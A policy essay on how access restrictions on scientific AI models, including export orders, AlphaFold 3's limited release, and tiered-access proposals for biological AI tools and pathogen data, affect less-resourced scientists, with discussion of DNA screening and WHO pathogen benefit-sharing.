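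All of these remedies need money or bargaining power, so they are much less useful to Uganda than to Germany. A poor country cannot threaten the United States with tariffs or build a rival to Fable. Its laboratories are also less able to follow Salathé's advice to explore alternatives, since running a second system takes staff time. A rule that affects scientists in Zurich and Kampala equally at first may therefore hurt those in Kampala for longer.

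It isn't clear that the government had the power to do this. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, provided no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests it didn't already have it. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* says the order undercut the administration's programme to export American AI, because foreign governments now have a good reason to distrust it.

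### Early access, China's draft and the Genesis Mission

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to work with the government on new models. The government can get access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the government has ended up with a licensing system in practice.

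A staged release favours some countries over others, while testing a model before release need not, since nobody outside the company has it yet. On 26 June OpenAI gave its newest model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step, but new models come out every few months, so short delays can add up. If a company released a model every three months and kept it to partners for the first month, everyone else would be a model behind for a third of the time.

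On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and give new open-source exports a simpler licence.

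The exemption protects a scientist in Kampala who has already downloaded a Chinese model or who wants to follow a method in a published paper. It gives her less assurance about the next model, which could still require a simplified licence. If Beijing delayed or refused that licence, she would lose a substitute that no American company controls. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and the draft may change before it is final.

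Governments can also build research AI and choose who uses it. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine the US national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. His order calls for strict vetting of non-government users and compliance with export controls. Foreign scientists will probably get in mainly as partners of American institutions, if at all. American taxpayers are paying for the platform, so it is natural for American scientists to come first. A chemist at a small Ohio college has at least as good a claim to it as a professor at Harvard, but her access depends on how much paperwork the department requires of her college.

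## AlphaFold 3 and its open replacements

Most of the restrictions described so far began in 2026, too recently for anyone to know how long they will last. AlphaFold 3 is an older case. Google DeepMind restricted access to the model in May 2024 but has since relaxed its terms, and other groups have built replacements.

AlphaFold models predict the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold up. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take as long as a PhD and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, usually within minutes or hours. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and drugs. It starts with a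 random cloud of atoms and adjusts their positions step by step until they form a plausible structure.

### From open code to ten predictions a day

DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, so other scientists could run and adapt the model. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European public research institute, also launched a free database of predicted protein structures, which held more than 200 million a year later. A scientist in Kampala needs only a web browser to look up a protein in the database.

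AlphaFold 3 came out on 8 May 2024 on much narrower terms. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) reported that it beat specialised tools in all but one category. But they published only pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run. Outside scientists had to use DeepMind's web server, which was free for non-commercial research and allowed ten predictions a day. They could choose small molecules only from a fixed list, so a chemist could not test a drug she had just designed on the server.

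AlphaFold 3's server at first allowed ten predictions a day. That is enough for a biologist who wants to know how two proteins interact, but Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia complained in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that it is far too few for scientists who develop new methods. Abramson and colleagues found that predictions of how antibodies bind kept improving as they ran the model from more random starting points, up to 1,000. If one server request covered five starting points, as in their standard run, covering all 1,000 for a single antibody would take 20 days. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20 predictions a day, and later to 30, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

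Poor laboratories could use the server without an expensive graphics processor or a programmer, so in one respect it suited them better than open code would have. The daily limit mainly hurt groups that wanted to run thousands of predictions, and these groups tend to be better equipped. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) suggested that a dozen students could log in separately and run 7,000 predictions a month, but labs with fewer students could not run that many this way. Open code can also help poor laboratories indirectly. After the release of AlphaFold 2, other groups used its code to build servers that were easier to use and versions for particular kinds of protein.

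### The scientists' letter and Nature's reply

Dunbrack had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He and nine colleagues, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argued that scientists could not properly check the paper's claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They also warned that training such models was becoming too expensive for universities, which would leave many discoveries to companies. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May, including some at universities in Ghana, Egypt, Brazil and Uruguay.

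*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors, including biosecurity, when deciding whether a paper needs open code. In an editorial, the journal said that most research worldwide is privately funded and does not appear in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should work with companies to get more of it published. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University saw a double standard, since *Nature* expects academics to provide their code. An opinion article in Undark argued that DeepMind should have released the paper only as a preprint until it was ready to share everything needed to reproduce the results.

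*Nature* was right that companies have alternatives. In a publication of the US National Academies, Anthony Gitter, who co-wrote the letter, notes that some developers post their models online and skip journals. He and his coauthors had no objection to that, but they did object to a company getting the prestige of peer review without the usual obligations. Publishing the paper without code still turned out much better than not publishing it, because AlQuraishi's group started from the pseudocode when it set out to reproduce the model.

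After more than 500 scientists had signed, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone can now download the code for non-commercial use, but scientists have to request the weights. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told fellow users that approval took two to three days, which is much less trouble than applying for GPT-Rosalind. The terms cover universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The invented public-health laboratory that struggled with OpenAI's paperwork would so be allowed to use AlphaFold 3, although at first DeepMind gave the weights only to scientists with an academic affiliation.

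DeepMind made its promise before any of the main replacements appeared, so the protest probably did more than competition to open the model to academics.

### What UNESCO asks for

The letter appealed to the scientific community's standards. The closest thing to an official version of them is the Recommendation on Open Science, which UNESCO (2021) adopted at its General Conference. It calls for scientific knowledge, including software and source code, to be available free to everyone as quickly as possible, regardless of location, nationality or income. It also says open-source licences should let people modify the code and share their own versions. UNESCO wants these principles to guide privately funded research too, but it addresses the Recommendation to governments and cannot compel DeepMind or *Nature* to follow it.

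UNESCO accepts restrictions that are "proportionate and justified" on grounds including national security, intellectual property, confidentiality and privacy. Where code cannot be open to all, specific users may still get it under defined criteria, which UNESCO expects public or other governing bodies to set. UNESCO also recognises that the need for a restriction may change over time.

These exceptions could cover both a fear of biological weapons and a wish to protect a drug business, so the question is whether the restrictions are proportionate. DeepMind's original terms seem hard to defend as proportionate, because it could have shown Dunbrack the code in confidence. The November terms are closer to what UNESCO describes, but DeepMind wrote the criteria itself and doesn't let users share the weights, which still hinders follow-up research. For example, *Blitz* (2026) describes a method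 that speeds up both AlphaFold 3 and an open model called Boltz-2. Its developers plan to release the faster Boltz-2 openly, but they are not sharing the model files they derived from AlphaFold 3.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

On the day it launched AlphaFold 3, DeepMind published *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the model could be "safely released" and did not materially increase risk compared with the best structure prediction tools already available. The company had consulted more than 50 experts. AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and does not design new proteins, so it is not the kind of tool that most worries people who propose tiered access. DeepMind planned a narrow trial of screening users' requests, mainly to learn how to screen them for riskier models in future.

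Griffin and colleagues assessed a release through a server, so their conclusion doesn't quite prove that DeepMind thought releasing the weights would also be safe. The commercial motive is clearer. DeepMind said the server balanced access for research against protecting its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reproduces a news report from *Nature*. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, was already using AlphaFold 3 for its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners, and the ban on new drug-like molecules protected that business.

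AlphaFold 3 is therefore weak evidence about restrictions imposed for safety, but better evidence about how quickly other groups can replace a scientific model that its owner withholds for any reason.

### How long the replacements took

By November 2024, the Chinese company Baidu had its own version of AlphaFold 3 and the start-up Ligo Biosciences had released one with limited abilities, according to CBIRT. The table lists the four best-known open projects. The developers reported their own accuracy results, so small differences between the results mean little.

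| Model | First release | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Licence | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 | Who built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial at first, then open to all uses | About equal at placing drug-like molecules (77% against 76%) | Chai Discovery, a start-up backed by OpenAI |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | Open to all uses | Similar | Scientists at MIT |
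| Protenix | January 2025 | 8 | Open to all uses | Higher, but only from version 1 in February 2026 | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025, as a preview | 17 | Open to all uses | Not yet equal on every task | A consortium of academic groups and companies |

The open replacements matter more to companies than to academics, who could request AlphaFold 3 itself six months after its paper was published. A start-up in Nairobi, however little money it has, cannot use AlphaFold 3 to develop a drug it wants to sell for a neglected disease, but it can use Boltz-1 or Protenix. A large drug company could pay to work with Isomorphic instead.

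The first replacements came close to AlphaFold 3's performance, but beating it on equal terms took longer. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports, based on ByteDance's results, that Protenix-v1 was the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests with the same training data cutoff, model size and computing budget for predictions. Protenix-v1 came out 21 months after AlphaFold 3. A second version followed in April 2026, according to the references in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026).

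Some of the newer models also need less computing power, which helps laboratories that have little of it. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) reports that Protenix-Mini, a smaller version of Protenix, scored less than 10% below the full model on five of six measures and 22% below it on the sixth.

But by then the best model was again private. In February 2026 Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, which AlQuraishi called an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic offers outsiders no server, and the 27-page report it published explains little about how the model works. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, thinks his team can match and even surpass IsoDDE using data already available. If he is right, an open equivalent may take no longer than it did for AlphaFold 3, but it could take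 much longer if Isomorphic's advantage comes from private data or an unpublished method.

### A million users in poorer countries

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database, including more than 1 million users in low- and middle-income countries. Google DeepMind's *Solving an extinction mystery* gives an earlier count of over 600,000 users in these countries, out of more than 2 million in total. Their share seems to have risen slightly, from about 30% to 33%, but the counts are too rounded to show much.

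These counts come from DeepMind, which has an interest in showing that its work benefits the world. They also seem high, since three million would be a quarter of the world's roughly 12 million researchers, a group that includes physicists and historians. DeepMind may be counting students, or some people more than once.

The category "low- and middle-income" is also very broad, since it includes China, India and Brazil. A million users in that group could include hundreds of thousands in Shanghai and Beijing and only a few hundred in Uganda. Most importantly, the figures are for the database, which grew out of AlphaFold 2 and was open from the start. They don't measure how many scientists in poor countries used AlphaFold 3 or were put off by its restrictions.

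Even so, the figures are good evidence that many scientists outside rich countries will use a free tool that needs no application or special equipment. They are much weaker evidence about discoveries, because they count someone who looks up one protein for a class the same as someone who develops a vaccine with the database's help. DeepMind's example of progress against malaria, a disease that kills mostly African children, comes from a team at Oxford. Africans may benefit greatly from that research, but it does not narrow the gap between African and British scientists. Finding out whether the database has narrowed that gap would require comparing the research of African biologists who could make use of predicted structures with that of similar biologists who could not, before and after 2021.

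### Who could afford to build a replacement

The groups that built open replacements for AlphaFold 3 had advantages that would not exist in every case. DeepMind had described its method in detail. All the scientific data it used for training were free and public, including the Protein Data Bank, which held about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades. The remaining obstacle was the cost of training, and the groups that could pay it were mostly well funded.

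Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that universities produce most of the publicly documented AI models in biology, so this field depends less on big companies than work on general language models does. But Boltz comes from MIT, one of the richest universities in the world, and its scientists trained Boltz-2 on a supercomputer owned by the drug company Recursion. The founder of a drug company also chairs OpenFold's executive committee, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Drug companies have a good reason to pay for open models, since they would otherwise depend on a competitor.

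Scientists in poorer countries can use what these groups release, but few could have built it, so they depend on other people's willingness to share, which can change. DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, and its decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. The database and the server are still running. If Google closed the server, a laboratory with its own graphics processors could switch to Protenix or Boltz the same week, but one with only a web browser would need somebody else to offer a free server.

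## Proposals for tiered access to biological AI tools and pathogen data

Google DeepMind alone decided who could use AlphaFold 3 and on what terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the same for their restricted models. Two proposals from early 2026 would replace such company-by-company decisions with common rules. One covers specialised biological AI tools like AlphaFold 3, and the other covers the virus data used to train such tools. Both would leave most tools and data open and make some provision for poorly funded laboratories.

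### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out rules for access to these tools. Carter and Butchello wrote it with help from more than 30 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

The first principle is that checks on users should depend on how risky a tool is and how much of it the user gets. The second is that developers should balance security against equitable access, so that legitimate scientists in unusual circumstances can still use the tools.

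A developer can let people download the full model (its code, training data and weights) or host the model and offer access through an API. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, whereas the developer can monitor API users for unusual activity and revoke their access. So from level 2 upwards, API users face only the checks that downloaders face one level lower.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
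|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not yet tested in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes and new experiments on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

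Developers would assign the levels, preferably with advice from biosecurity experts. A tool would get a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established method exists for assigning levels, so two developers could put similar tools on different levels. They expect levels 3 and 4 to have fewer tools than the lower levels.

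### One laboratory and two tools

Suppose the invented public-health laboratory that struggled with GPT-Rosalind's paperwork wants two of these tools.

The first is the level 1 tool that predicts protein interactions. The laboratory can download, modify and share the tool without identifying itself, but may not be able to use it if it lacks a suitable computer or someone who can install the software. Carter and Butchello therefore distinguish openness from accessibility. A free website that runs the tool would help this laboratory more than the code would, though somebody has to pay for the computers.

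The second is a level 4 tool, which the laboratory wants to use to judge whether a variant in its samples is unusually dangerous. For API access, a scientist there would confirm an email address or phone number and show that she works for a relevant institution. She would then have a video call or show a government ID. She would also need to show that she belongs to the scientific community, using publications, her employer's mission or a reasonable explanation. If a training course on preventing misuse existed, she would take that too.

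She could probably manage all of this in a few days. She would not need the written policy on misuse by insiders that OpenAI requires.

Before letting her download the model, the developer would also check her project plans, for example by looking at grant documents, confirming that her institution supports or oversees the work, or calling a colleague who knows about it. The laboratory may have no grant to show, because its money comes from the health ministry's ordinary budget, but a letter from the director might be enough.

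Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They propose flexibility, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge each application. But a reviewer who has never heard of a laboratory could use the same flexibility to reject its application.

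The framework could also burden less-resourced scientists who build tools. Anyone who releases a level 3 or 4 tool has to vet its users for years, which takes staff and money. A University of Virginia academic adds in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and weights openly, and that most would give little credit for a managed release. A professor at a rich university might accept both the expense and the lost credit, but a small group that could bear neither might have to choose between ignoring the rules and not releasing its tool. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that would do the vetting, which would largely solve this if the funders agreed.

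### Five levels of pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting some of the data instead. EBRC (2026), an engineering-biology research consortium, points out that the main US rules on dangerous pathogens cover who may possess them but not who may read their genetic sequences. The paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

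| Level | Kind of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they infect | Confirmed identity |
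| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread and cause disease | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to humans | Screening in advance |

The controls would apply only to newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public. They would also be lifted for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly during an outbreak saves lives.

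Level 1 is broader than the phrase "dual-use pathogen data of concern" suggests, since it includes plain virus sequences. A public-health laboratory that sequences samples from sick animals would produce level 1 data every week. Its chief scientist would have to classify the data before collecting them, and a committee would then review her decision. The outbreak exemption would spare her these steps once an outbreak was known, but it would help less in the weeks before, when her sequences might be the first sign of one.

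Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Institutional or regional committees would make most decisions, and the board would handle the most worrying experiments. The rules would bind companies as well as scientists with government grants. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still described the data levels as a proposal in September 2026.

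For levels 3 and 4, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send in code to run on the data and could take out only results that had passed a check. The operator would not let them take out the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

### What happened when viruses were left out of Evo 2

The case for controlling data depends on whether training data determine what a model can do. The best evidence comes from Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on the genomes of a wide range of organisms. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The model made poor predictions about viruses that infect humans.

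A team including some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, and its predictions about them improved. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, found that it did worse on virus tests when it was trained without viral proteins.

Leaving data out weakens a model, but anyone who has the weights and the missing data can undo part of the effect. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the data themselves need protection. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the team retrained Evo 2 on existing sequences, and the proposed controls would cover only new data, so they could not have prevented the retraining.

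The proposal therefore also assumes that the most dangerous abilities will require new experimental results and not just sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this worked generally. Even with better predictions, producing a working weapon would still take much more work.

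Leaving viruses out of an open model affects virology groups unequally, even though everyone gets the same weakened version. A well-equipped group can restore the missing ability, while one without graphics processors or a programmer cannot. However, if the riskiest data were secure, developers would have less reason to withhold their models' weights. That would benefit less-resourced scientists in most other fields, who greatly outnumber virologists.

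### Experience with DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have vetted their customers for years. For a harmless sequence, good practice is to check that the customer belongs to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and a signature from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello modelled their user checks on this practice but made them milder because an AI tool supplies only information.

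Nucleic acid synthesis screening has mostly been voluntary. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) reported that no country legally required it. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for a US requirement and says many of the largest providers already screen.

*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening does not hamper peaceful uses, but this is a legal argument about what the treaty allows. Testing it in practice would require knowing how many legitimate customers synthesis companies turn away and where those customers work. Carter and Butchello report that the companies worry about equitable access but give no refusal rates. The open letter asks companies to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat.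 If those records also covered refusals by country and type of institution, they would show whether small laboratories in poor countries have more trouble buying DNA.

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that tested whether AI could disguise dangerous sequences so that DNA screening software would miss them. Some of the data and tools could have helped someone evade screening, so Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works on DNA screening, offered tiered access to them.

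Carter and Butchello describe a small, unnamed international organisation that was planning to release very similar material. It intended to check each applicant's identity, link to the life sciences and reason for asking, and it expected the staff time and legal fees to be a burden. Carter and Butchello do not say how many people applied to either scheme or who was approved, so these cases show the burden of vetting on the organisations that do it but not whether the vetting is fair.

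### Checking a scientist without a famous employer

In the invented example from the first section, only 20% of less-resourced scientists worked at an institution that qualified, compared with 80% of other scientists. This was the largest difference between the groups, so reducing it would help most.

A regional body could vet applicants. Its staff would know the local laboratories and languages, and they could visit applicants instead of searching for them online. If this raised the share of scientists at qualifying institutions from 20% to 60%, access for the less-resourced group would rise from 3.4% to 10%.

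If a vetting body had five staff and cost $300,000 a year, each decision would cost $600 with 500 applications a year, but $6,000 with 50. So it would make sense only if several AI companies accepted its decisions. They might hesitate, since the body could come under pressure from governments or favour the best-known university in the capital.

References from funders or biosafety associations would be much cheaper, because these organizations already know the people they would vouch for. Carter and Butchello describe a foundation that shares biological datasets and has not needed formal checks, since it has worked mostly with people it knows. This is efficient but leaves out scientists the foundation doesn't know. Major international funders of health research give low-income countries very little, so few scientists there have a funder who could vouch for them. More of them could get a reference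 from a biosafety association, but an association knows whether a laboratory stores its samples safely, which is weak evidence of what a scientist would do with an AI model.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a scheme based on the identity checks that banks use to prevent money laundering. Scientists would apply for access through their institutions, which would vouch for them and could also sponsor outsiders such as collaborators and independent researchers. A scientist in Kampala with a partner at a trusted university could get access quickly and at almost no cost.

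An institution that repeatedly sponsored people who caused problems could lose access for all its scientists, and companies would share lists of those they had excluded. A cautious compliance office would therefore refuse to sponsor anyone the institution did not employ. Feldman and colleagues count a refusal to sponsor someone as evidence of risk, though it may only mean that nobody at the university had heard of the applicant. A limited penalty, such as losing the right to sponsor outsiders for a year, would make universities less nervous.

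Feldman and colleagues leave deadlines and appeals to each company. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee both, pointing out that the committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide, and that their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

Appeals would raise overall access only slightly. In the same example, companies refused 30% of the less-resourced applicants from qualifying institutions. If appeals reversed a third of those refusals, the group's access would rise only from 3.4% to 3.8%, because most of its members never receive a decision they could appeal. Appeals are still worth having because they help some applicants and force companies to give reasons. However, they take staff time, and a scientist without a lawyer is less likely to use them. Deadlines take less staff time, but a reviewer in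 a hurry may refuse an unfamiliar applicant to be safe.

Subsidised secure computing would help laboratories that pass every check on their staff but cannot protect sensitive data. FABBS (2026), a US federation of scientific societies, warned that stricter NIH security rules could concentrate data analysis in a few institutions that can afford to comply. Those rules mainly protect human data, but the costs would be similar for virus data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a shared trusted research environment that small laboratories could use, with user fees helping to run it. Those fees could still exclude poor laboratories unless someone else paid them.

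Access also depends on who runs the computers. Carter and Butchello note that some foreign scientists could find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal their research interests. Many of them would find a regional host more acceptable, but that host would have to buy expensive AI hardware and defend it against intruders.

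### Virus samples in return for benefits

Poorer countries have a stronger claim than most outsiders to tools trained on pathogen data, because some of the data come from their patients. Indonesia made a similar claim about vaccines in 2007. H5N1 bird flu had killed dozens of people there, and Indonesia had been sending virus samples to laboratories linked to WHO. It stopped sending them when it learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might never be able to afford.

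WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use WHO's laboratory network help pay for it. Companies that receive the viruses also sign contracts, in which vaccine makers can, for example, promise WHO a share of their production in a pandemic. The framework covers only flu, and the contracts apply only when companies receive physical samples. AI models don't need physical samples, and a company that can make a vaccine from a genetic sequence may not need them either.

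Countries began negotiating a broader agreement in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) explains that nobody can sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. After a round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that they aim to have it ready for May 2027.

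Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, compares the two main proposals. Under the African countries' plan, countries would always keep control of the samples and data they provided. A manufacturer that wanted access would have to promise to donate 10% of any resulting products and set aside another 10% at cost. The European Union's plan would let scientists keep sharing sequences through various databases, some of which allow anonymous use. Critics of the African plan say it could slow research, while critics of the European plan say it would let companies take the data and give nothing back.

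Negotiators also disagree about how much the WHO Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex should settle in advance. Some want it to include complete standard contracts, while others want only minimum terms, which WHO would then turn into a separate contract with each manufacturer (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025.

The African plan and Bloomfield's trusted research environment have nearly the same technical design. In both, researchers analyze the data where they are stored and take away only the results. Bloomfield wants to prevent misuse and the African countries want to keep their bargaining power, but one well-run regional facility could do both. They would have to agree on what counts as a result, because a model's trained weights contain much of what can be learned from the data. An African country that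 let a company take the weights away would give up most of its bargaining power.

The argument from reciprocity can rest on fairness or on practical grounds. Fairness justifies giving countries something in return for what they share, but not necessarily an AI tool. A country that supplies Ebola samples might reasonably prefer vaccines. Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* lists technology transfer and research collaborations among the possible benefits, and access to a restricted model could count as either.

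The argument from reciprocity also depends on how much data poorer countries supply. Rich countries produced most of the coronavirus sequences during the Covid-19 pandemic because they had the money and machines. Poorer countries' contribution is more valuable than its size suggests, since an early sample of a new virus can be worth more than another sequence of a familiar one. But many of the experimental results in levels 3 and 4 come from expensive laboratories, most of them in rich countries, so poorer countries have a weaker claim to those results on grounds of reciprocity.

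The practical argument is that countries that feel cheated will stop sharing samples. Indonesia's refusal shows that this can happen, and it seems to have worked, since the framework followed four years later. The resentment persists. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia said at the November talks that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic. However, Indonesia was angry about vaccines, which its people needed to survive. A government is less likely to withhold samples because its virologists were refused an AI model, especially since withholding them could delay a vaccine for its own people. Being refused AI models would more plausibly add to an existing grievance.

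Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, would separate access to pandemic products from the sharing of pathogen data. Governments would require any manufacturer that wanted to sell these products to sign an access agreement with WHO, whether or not it had used shared data. AI companies could similarly reserve places for scientists in poorer countries without requiring samples in return. That would avoid arguments about whose sequences had gone into a model, but it would also leave those countries with less to bargain with.

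### Who would suffer most from an engineered outbreak

The best argument for restrictions, from a poor country's point of view, is that poor countries have more to fear from misuse than rich ones do. If someone used AI to make a dangerous virus, it would probably spread worldwide. Countries with few hospital beds, nurses and oxygen supplies would lose more of their patients. If vaccines went to rich countries first, as they did in the Covid-19 pandemic, poorer countries would also wait longer for protection.

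They would give up relatively little in exchange. In the first section's example, restrictions reduced the better-resourced group's research by 32 units and the less-resourced group's by only 4.8. So even a government that cared only about its own people might want strict rules. Bloomfield and colleagues write that no country would benefit from the spread of such abilities. On this view, people who object to restrictions on behalf of poorer countries may be defending a few scientists in a way that harms everyone else who lives there.

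Past pandemics mostly support the premise that poorer countries lose a larger share of their people. The flu pandemic of 1918 killed a much larger share of the population in India than in the United States. Covid-19 is a less clear case. Many African countries reported fewer deaths per head than Europe did, partly because they failed to record many deaths and partly because their populations were younger, which might not protect them against an engineered virus.

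But the argument is a stronger reason to keep weapons makers out than to exclude a particular public-health laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that restrictions cut the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1%, and that such a pandemic would kill 24 million people. The restrictions would then save an average of 24,000 lives a year. If admitting 20 more laboratories in poor countries reduced that benefit by 1%, an average of 240 more people would die each year, or 12 for each laboratory.

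A laboratory that tracks outbreaks could plausibly save more than 12 lives a year by detecting measles or Ebola sooner, if the model was what made earlier detection possible. If admitting such laboratories cancelled 10% of the benefit of restricting access, each would have to save 120 lives a year, which is much harder. Nobody knows the true percentage. It would presumably be lower for laboratories that used the model through an API than for those that downloaded it, so the exposure argument is a reason to offer laboratories monitored access before refusing them altogether.

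If poorer countries have the most to lose, they also have a strong claim to help decide how strict the restrictions should be. Yet Congress would set up the Pathogen Data Board, and Bloomfield and colleagues want other countries to adopt similar rules afterwards. They say the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts them, which gives countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia some leverage. Seats on the board for experts from these countries would cost very little, and their governments would have more reason to adopt rules they had helped write.

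## What happened when access to other research tools was tightened or opened

Proposals for vetting AI users rest largely on guesses about whom the checks would shut out, but researchers have measured what happened when access to some older research tools changed. The United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens after 2001, and in 2025 it barred institutions in six countries from some of its medical data. In the 1990s, satellite images and genetically engineered mice became cheaper and easier to get. These tools are not much like AI models, but the scientists who wanted them faced the same obstacles of paperwork, nationality and price.

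### Pathogen rules after the anthrax letters

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris had some training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group. When the supplier told him customers had to run an established laboratory, he faxed false information on forged letterhead and gave his home address. The supplier sent the vials, and its staff became suspicious only because he phoned to complain about the delay and described the experiments he was planning.

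Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the US rules on dangerous pathogens to this case. From 1997, laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving "select agents", the microbes and toxins the government considers most dangerous. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that had the bacterium, but the official list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not shipped or received any since 1997 did not have to register.

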